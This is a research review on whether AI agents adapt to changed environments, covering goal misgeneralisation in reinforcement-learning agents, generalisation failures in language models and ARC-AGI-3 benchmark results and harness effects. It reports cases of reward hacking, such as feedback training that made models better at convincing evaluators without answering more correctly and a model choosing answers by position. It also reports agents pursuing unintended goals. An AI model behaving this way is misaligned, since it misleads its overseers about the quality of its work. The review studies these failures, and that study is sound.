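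The researchers also tested MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible moves. MuZero had set records on Atari games, but it adapted poorly when the reward changed in a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) investigated why models fail to help by comparing three simple model-based agents that learned the original task about equally fast. Only one adapted during the second phase. It predicted one step ahead and used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, including ones it could no longer visit. Another updated only the state it was in, so the lower reward never affected its values for states back across the one-way passage. The third predicted two steps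 ahead on the assumption that it would keep behaving as before, so its model still reflected its old behaviour.

Wan and colleagues believe that the failure to update unvisited states partly explains MuZero's result. They also found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models from images, adapted poorly in a task with a simulated robot arm. The results show that a prediction about one place is of little use elsewhere unless the agent's planning takes it into account there. But all three systems date from 2019 or 2020, and their training never rewarded them for responding to a change, so the results do not show that model-based agents in general cannot adapt.

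### Evidence from inside networks

The theorems extract a model from an agent's choices, so they can miss knowledge that the agent uses badly. Richens and colleagues note that examining a network's activity may reveal a model even when poor planning gives the agent high regret. Some language-model agents write their model of a game as a readable program, but in most networks researchers have to search for the model.

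Richens and Everitt describe a well-known case in which researchers studied a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activity. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for some positions outside its training data. This shows that the network used the representation, but representing the current position does not amount to modelling what follows from each move.

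The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network that had learned the game without a built-in model or planning procedure. They trained linear classifiers that could predict from the network's activity, square by square, where the agent would later walk and push boxes. These planned routes improved when the network had extra time to compute before moving. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent often followed it.

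The two-step task cannot provide the evidence that this intervention does. The habits that Akam and colleagues simulated contain no representation of a future route that an intervention could alter. But every Sokoban level follows the same rules, so the network could plan with rules stored permanently in its weights. If a new version allowed players to pull boxes, the network might keep planning competently for the old game.

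## When skill carries over and the goal does not

An agent can plan competently towards the wrong goal. Suppose the marked squares in every Sokoban training level lay along the bottom wall. A network trained on those levels might learn to push boxes to the bottom wall, and keep doing so just as skilfully when the marks were elsewhere. An agent's skill and its goal can therefore generalise separately. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) similarly distinguishes an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. A fall in score does not show whether the agent's ability or its disposition has changed.

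### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a version of the game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

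Agents missed the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in 2 per cent of the training levels. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

"Move right" and "go to the end wall" describe the agent's training behaviour equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor moved the agent straight through the wall in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is hard to name one goal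 for the whole agent.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) contrast this with a breakdown of skill, using a single agent that earned points by visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, a partner program visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, its skill broke down and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that used a wrong order, it expertly followed the partner around the obstacles but kept losing points, and scored worse than if it had stood still.

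The rewards in these experiments were correct. When a reward is wrongly specified, an agent can earn it without doing what its designers wanted. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a wrongly specified reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its training reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur together.

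The distinction between skill and goal matters when someone tries to fix the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A more accurate model should make the agent less clumsy in new places, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, it will also reach that goal more reliably.

Both definitions in this literature rely on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ and require

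$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

where the left side is the path's probability if something is pursuing one of a list of possible goals, and the right side its probability under a range of fixed rules with no goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent. For a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed, the figure was 0.07. In large environments the calculation becomes impractical. Shah and colleagues require that the model could quickly be tuned to do the intended task, and that its actual behaviour amounts to doing some other task well. They state that the model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything.

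### How often training must separate the goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies throughout training. The reward then cannot favour the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a few training levels separate the goals.

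In one task, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of training mazes, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may stop at this policy. In the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1 per cent of cases were enough to prevent this.

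Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on levels with high regret, as AdA's designers did for other reasons. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly in the mazes where the cheese has moved, so those mazes come up more often in training. This lowered the proportion of these mazes needed in the corner task to 1 per cent or less. But the approach depends on a good estimate of regret. In a more complex task with keys and chests, one such method with a poor estimate did worse than ordinary training.

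### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

The coin and cheese experiments each pit one intended goal against one substitute. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured a much wider range of choices and related them to the agents' training history. Their agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes, seen from above. They earned 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and the experimenters trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, or 108 agents including the original 12.

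The tests used 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the experimenters recorded which object it reached first, if either. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

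$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

No set of scores could describe an agent that chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 89.7 per cent figure also covers 190 further agents, whose training included mazes with an irrelevant second object.

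Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the training object. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things.

Preferences from the first stage of training lasted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also interfered with the later training. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

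### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts these preferences without examining the trained network. It describes an agent by ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape, and lets training change them. An object with features $\phi$ (a list of ones and zeros) has the value $V=\phi\cdot Sw$, which plays the part of the score $s$. The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. In each stage, the method adjusts $w$ to make reaching the goal more likely, with a term that stops the value from growing forever. If the stage runs to completion without an irrelevant object, the result is

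$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi .$$

Here $\tau$ is a fitted constant, and the goal's value ends at $1/\tau$. The change is proportional to the difference between $1/\tau$ and the goal's current value. In a simplified case, all features are learned equally fast, none affects another, every value starts at zero and $1/\tau$ is 1. Training on red crosses then gives 0.5 each to red and to crosses. But after training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.5, so only another 0.5 remains to be shared between red and crosses.

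| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The simplified rule already reproduces the lasting preference for diamonds, the stronger preference for red and the weaker one for crosses. The fitted matrix adds the differences between features. Starting from zero, it assigns about two thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44 per cent of a red diamond's value to its shape.

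Brown and Young used one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The next table compares the average error of their predictions with that of simpler methods. The error is measured as KL divergence, and lower is better.

| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
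| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Holding out a quarter of the training histories barely changed the first result, so the method was not just memorising agents. An agent's earlier training clearly matters, but the order of the stages matters much less on average, except when two goals share a feature, where it has a strong effect. Scores fitted to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, so there is still room for improvement.

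These small worlds suit the method. Every object combines one colour and one shape, so adding up feature values is a natural description, but it may fail for goals that do not divide into parts. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages. They also trained each agent only once, relying on the many similar histories instead of repeated runs.

### Goals or weighted responses

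The equation for $w$ closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed to describe how animals learn to associate signals with food or shocks. In that model, the value $V_i$ of each signal present changes by

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\beta\Big(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the most that the outcome can support, the sum covers all the signals present, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. If a light already predicts food, a tone that later accompanies the light gains little value, because hardly any shortfall remains. Psychologists call this blocking. It is also what happened to the crosses after training on red diamonds. Brown and Young acknowledge the resemblance and took inspiration from such models.

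This suggests a deflationary reading, on which the agents have no goals in any demanding sense. Each colour and shape on the screen attracts the agent to some degree, and the agent moves towards the object with the strongest total attraction. The agents' orderly choices do not count against this reading, because fixed strengths of attraction always produce a consistent ranking. Nor does the formal test of Langosco and colleagues, since the agent's path towards an object looks the same whether it represents that object as a goal or responds to its colour.

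An earlier study shows that describing agents in terms of goals can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. Images encode yellow as red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Offered a yellow gem and a green line, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, although their training differed only in its random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the apparent preference for yellow mostly to an arbitrary choice of colour channel. This choice explained about half of the variation between agents in one test, so other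 factors also contributed. They add that the effect may be confined to toy problems, since real images rarely contain such pure colours.

The deflationary reading explains an agent's choice of object well, but its route less well. The agents found their way around walls in mazes they had never seen, and a simple pull towards a colour would not produce that behaviour. A fixed response to the whole image might, but the experiments do not show what the networks computed.

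Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measurement could settle such questions. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its goal can always be described more finely. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. But some descriptions fit worse than others, as the wall in CoinRun showed. The useful question is whether calling something a goal predicts behaviour that a list of weighted features does not.

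### Evidence that would favour a goal

Animal researchers test for this with outcome devaluation. As *Predictive representations* (2024) describes it, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets the rat eat its fill and watches whether it still presses when no food follows. The rat should stop if it presses because it wants the food, but carry on if pressing has become a habit, since nothing has made the pressing itself less attractive. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often carry on. Researchers also change the link between action and outcome, as in the two-step task with reversed transitions.

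Brown and Young's agents could not take such a test without further training. Their networks receive only the current picture of the maze, so they cannot record that crosses have become worthless. An agent with a memory and access to its past rewards could take it. The sphere-visiting agent came close to being tested this way, since it could observe its losses and still followed the wrong partner. Its following evidently did not depend on earning points, but whether it was a habit or a goal in itself remains open. One could find out by changing what the agent's controls do and seeing whether it found a new way to keep up with its partner.

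Researchers can also look for a goal inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on reaching a goal square in a grid described in text. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. This looks like goal-directed behaviour, because the key was useful only for reaching the goal.

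With the door removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves led towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. A learned association between keys and success would explain this behaviour better than the goal the model had been given.

Arghal and colleagues could decode from the model's activity a rough map of its own position and the goal's, along with several of its coming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A plan to reach a represented location is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal than a ranking of colours is. But showing that the model uses the map to choose its actions would require an intervention like the one on the Sokoban network, in this case moving the goal on the internal map.

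### Language models that keep a skill and stop using it

Similar failures occur in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. Gopher could also handle one or three unknowns, but given $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness.

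Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a failure of this sort to rule out a loss of skill as the cause. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer school science questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model took each role about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model now took the Alice role almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B.

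Reinforcement had selected between two stored policies. If policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average training reward $r_i$, the total reward is $\sum_i w_i r_i$, and training shifts weight towards the policy with the highest $r_i$, regardless of how that policy behaves outside training. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when two different sets of exam questions replaced the labels. In another version, the labels were years. After training on questions from 2025, the model did poorly on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve its performance on 2027.

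Barzdukas and colleagues put the two roles into the model themselves, so their results show that such a failure is possible at this scale, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The results also do not require the model to have a goal in either role, because a behavioural switch triggered by the label would produce them too.

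## Language-model agents in games they have not seen

The target square was known in the grid where GPT-OSS-20B kept fetching a useless key. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, an agent has to discover both the goal and the rules by acting. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best language models scored under 1 per cent. By November one had scored 100 per cent. The rise is good evidence that language models can adapt to unfamiliar environments, but some of it came from changes in the software around them.

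### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between its turns, so quick reactions give no advantage. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. They assumed only that a player understands objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act on purpose.

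The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 to judge entries to its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so an agent built around the public games should have little advantage on the hidden ones.

A public game called ls20 shows what an agent has to work out. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe the version from a preview of the benchmark. The agent has four arrow keys. The first level contains an exit door, a key and an object that changes the key's shape, but the agent sees only coloured cells. It has to make several discoveries:

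1. Pressing the arrow keys shows which group of cells it controls.
2. A bar at the edge of the picture shrinks as it moves. When the bar runs out, the level restarts, so each attempt allows only a limited number of moves.
3. Using one of the objects alters the shape of the key.
4. The door lets the agent out only if the key has the right shape.

The agent then has to plan a route that fits within the remaining moves. Only the start of the next level shows that it has succeeded. The second level adds objects that refill the bar, and the key's colour matters as well as its shape in the third. By the eighth level, the agent can see only part of the map. An agent that treated every level as a new game would have to rediscover the key and the door each time.

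### What the score measures

Suppose a typical successful player completes a level in $h$ actions on a first attempt, and the agent needs $a$. Unless the agent was faster, its score for the level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human player scores 25 per cent on a level. The foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many, when the level would be worth only 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

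The total is therefore not the share of games the agent solved. If it completed every level but took twice as many actions as people did, it would score 25 per cent. If it matched people on the first three of five levels but never completed the fourth, it would score 40 per cent.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it, so "People can solve every environment" means only that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

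### From under 1 per cent to 100

A *harness* is the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The table shows scores that the foundation measured, in per cent.

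| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. Faisal (2026) gives the November scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

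Launch coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two models used different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

The foundation announced the results of its competition on 4 December. Entrants had to publish their code and run their agents offline, which ruled out the large commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, and that nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required 100 per cent. Open models on modest hardware thus came close to the best commercial scores on the Standard harness, although the competition used different hidden games and let entrants design their own harnesses.

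### How a harness can hide an ability

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the July result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. When they examined its attempts, they found two causes in the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 of its most recent pictures, while a single later level can take a person 50 actions.

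The researchers changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion of old messages with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. With the same weights, the model went from playing very poorly to playing not far below the level of the average tester.

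GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

More thinking helped considerably with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Constantin adds that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter when the effort was set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the better record of the game probably accounts for much of the benefit. With the Standard harness, the model may have used the extra thinking mostly to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

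AdA and the Rubik's cube policy also did worse when experimenters limited or erased their memory. A harness that discards a model's memory removes what the model needs to adapt. A low score then shows that the model adapts badly in that harness, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability to adapt. Testers can check for that ability by restoring the memory without adding any advice about the task.

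Agents can keep their memory outside their hidden reasoning. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, describes research in which agents kept their history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. These agents scored about as well as agents using two harnesses that were more specialised, and used between 4.2 and 5.8 times fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

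### Harnesses that supply a strategy

A harness can also make a model look more adaptable than it is, if its designers build in their own knowledge of the games. The foundation asked researchers to develop general harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with and without it. The model could evidently read the pictures and choose legal moves, since it did so well in the first game, but the harness's benefit did not carry over to the second. The foundation concluded that such harnesses are a poor measure of general ability.

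A harness called Schema gives a model more than a plain memory but less than a strategy for particular games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how it makes the model decide what the objects are, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With Claude models, Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games in July. The method contains nothing specific to keys or doors, so it could apply to many games, but the model did not have to think of it. The score is also slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a second model or setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

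Built-in help does not always raise scores. Tufa Labs won a prize for the best open entry in June with a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running short programs. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that the model did better when it improvised than when it used hand-made tools.

### Rules that the model writes down

By September, GPT-6 Astra could formulate rules without Schema's instructions. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, expressing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. In ls20, for example, a rule might be that the exit works only when the key's shape matches the door.

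Unlike a list of past moves, a rule of this kind covers situations the agent has not yet met. The agent can also test it. If the shape matches but the exit stays shut, the rule needs another condition. This makes Astra's notes better evidence of a world model than the theorems about low regret, because nobody has to infer the model from the agent's choices.

The notes could still be commentary with little influence on the agent's moves. An experimenter could test this by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether the agent's next moves follow the new rule, much as researchers altered the planned route inside the Sokoban network. In Schema, the link to the moves is more direct because the agent plans with the program itself.

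*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that relies heavily on written rules. Its agents test a guess about a game with a short series of actions. They then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which remain available after the model's context fills up. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices together, so it is not clear how much the files contributed.

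### Could search explain the scores?

An agent can complete many of these levels without understanding anything about them. Rudakov and colleagues built one that contains no language model and needs no training. It divides the picture into single-coloured regions and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It keeps a map of every state it has reached and what each action led to. In each state it tries the most promising action it has not yet tried there. If no promising action is left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that still has one. It tries less promising actions only when the better ones have run out.

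In eight-hour runs on the six preview games, this agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19, while random play completed nine. On the three private games, an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed five levels, one fewer than random play.

The search agent's map records the result of each action tried in each state, but it contains no general rules. Learning where "up" leads from one state does not help the agent predict where it leads from any other. The agent therefore got stuck where the number of states grew too large, including in ls20 from the third level on. The map also depends on the agent seeing the whole state and on each action always having the same result from a given state.

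The preview suited blind search because it ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The present score penalises long searches. If people need 40 actions for a level, the foundation stops an agent after 200, and even without that limit a search that took 4,000 would earn only 0.01 per cent. The small number of actions Astra took is therefore strong evidence that it did not search blindly within the game.

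Astra may well search through possible moves in its reasoning, because the score does not count computation. But this search requires a model of the game, since Astra has to predict what each move would do, including moves it has never made in that state.

### Prior knowledge and similar games

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models, unlike people, work well only where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly. Astra's results five months later mean that either this limit had weakened or the games lay within the model's knowledge after all.

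The second is more plausible than the lack of words and numbers suggests. Rudakov and colleagues describe ls20 in terms of keys, doors and energy because these are familiar to anyone who has played video games. A language model has read a great deal about such things and uses that knowledge to choose what to try first. This may partly explain how it used fewer actions than most people.

Prior knowledge cannot supply the particular facts of a hidden game, such as which object changes the key, so the agent has to discover them. People rely on prior knowledge in the same way, and the predictor that allowed for every coin bias also needed its prior to learn from the tosses. It is unclear how the model would cope when its expectations are wrong. Designers could test this with games that break the usual conventions, such as one in which a matching key locks the door.

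Training on similar games is harder to rule out, because hiding the test games does not prevent it. The foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier grid puzzles. Specialised training can produce good scores on those puzzles without broad knowledge of the world. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, far too few to hold such knowledge, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the previous year's competition had scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), though the two test sets differ.

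A recently released game can still be familiar to a model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and that data could have included writing about the original.

Astra did much better with the harness that gave it a fuller memory of the current attempt. This is some evidence against the idea that it simply recognised games it had memorised, because a model that knew a game's rules from training should need little such memory. Training on many similar games could instead have taught Astra how to explore and infer rules, as billions of XLand tasks did for AdA. It would then be adapting to each game, but only within a family of similar games, and the scores do not show how broad that family is.

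### When a strategy stops working

Every action an agent spends on a wrong guess lowers its score, so playing efficiently requires dropping wrong guesses quickly. Astra must therefore either drop them about as fast as a typical person or make fewer of them. The total number of actions is not enough to tell which.

Giving up a rule that has worked for several levels is a different problem, because all the earlier evidence supports the rule. ARC-AGI-3 tests this only partly. As Rudakov and colleagues describe the games, each level adds new elements and keeps the old ones. When colour starts to matter in ls20, matching the key's shape is no longer enough, but it is still necessary. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent can extend its rules, but doesn't show that it would discard a rule that had become false.

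Some agents save actions by assuming that the rules will not change. Reki, the runner-up for the June prize, stops clicking on a type of object for the rest of the level once it detects that clicking has no effect. This is sensible while the rules are fixed, but Reki would miss an object that became active later. An agent that keeps a written list of rejected guesses runs the same risk unless it sometimes reconsiders them.

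An agent that does not record its failures can repeat them, as a programming error in Rudakov and colleagues' search agent shows. When an action caused the level to restart, the agent did not mark it as tried. That action could then remain the nearest untried one, so the agent kept going back to it and restarting the level. In the official evaluation, the agent completed 12 levels of the private games, compared with a median of 16 in later runs.

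Better memory would have prevented this loop, but it may also make an outdated rule harder to give up. A model that keeps its reasoning keeps its mistakes along with its discoveries, while one that works out the game again on every turn might notice a change sooner. An experimenter could test this by having agents with and without preserved reasoning complete several levels of ls20, then making the object that used to change the key's shape change its colour instead. Other copies of the same agents would continue under the old rules. Comparing how many actions the agents with each kind of memory took to stop using the changed object in the old way would show whether the memory that raises scores under fixed rules delays adaptation when a rule changes.

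## What adaptation and brittleness imply about AI failure

Suppose an object in ls20 changes its effect partway through a game, and a model keeps using it in the old way. One observer may conclude that the model never understood the game, and another that a system so easily confused can't do much harm. If the model drops the old rule at once, one observer may expect it to be reliable in real work, while another may worry about how well it would pursue a goal that nobody intended. People draw all four conclusions about AI systems in general, and each depends on assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour.

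### "It failed the variant, so it never had the ability"

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The agent does well on a task and badly on a variant of it.
2. The variant requires the same ability and is no harder.
3. The test gives the agent a fair chance to show the ability.
4. So the agent never had the ability, even when it was doing well.

Machine vision researchers have often reasoned similarly. Networks can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see, and Brendel and colleagues took this as a sign of "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". Firestone (2020) quotes the remark in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* and objects that such failures may have superficial causes.

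The objection rests on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a support. They seem to know that unsupported things fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

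Something similar may explain part of the difference in vision. A network receives every pixel, whereas people's eyes have limited sharpness. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool networks that received them through a model of the human retina. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly called them dogs. Limiting people in the way that machines are limited can also narrow the gap. Some networks label certain patterns of noise as a crossword puzzle, but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from the same list chose the same label as the networks more often than chance would predict.

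Some failures can't be explained this way. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. The pictures were plain and there were only two possible answers, so Firestone accepts that these networks lacked the ability.

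The PPO agent that lost at Pong when its opponent stood still is a similar case. It saw the same picture and had the same controls as before, and its opponent was weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 does not satisfy the third premise, because the harness kept deleting the model's reasoning. Gemma's score of zero on questions labelled B, which it had learned to answer in its other role, does not satisfy it either.

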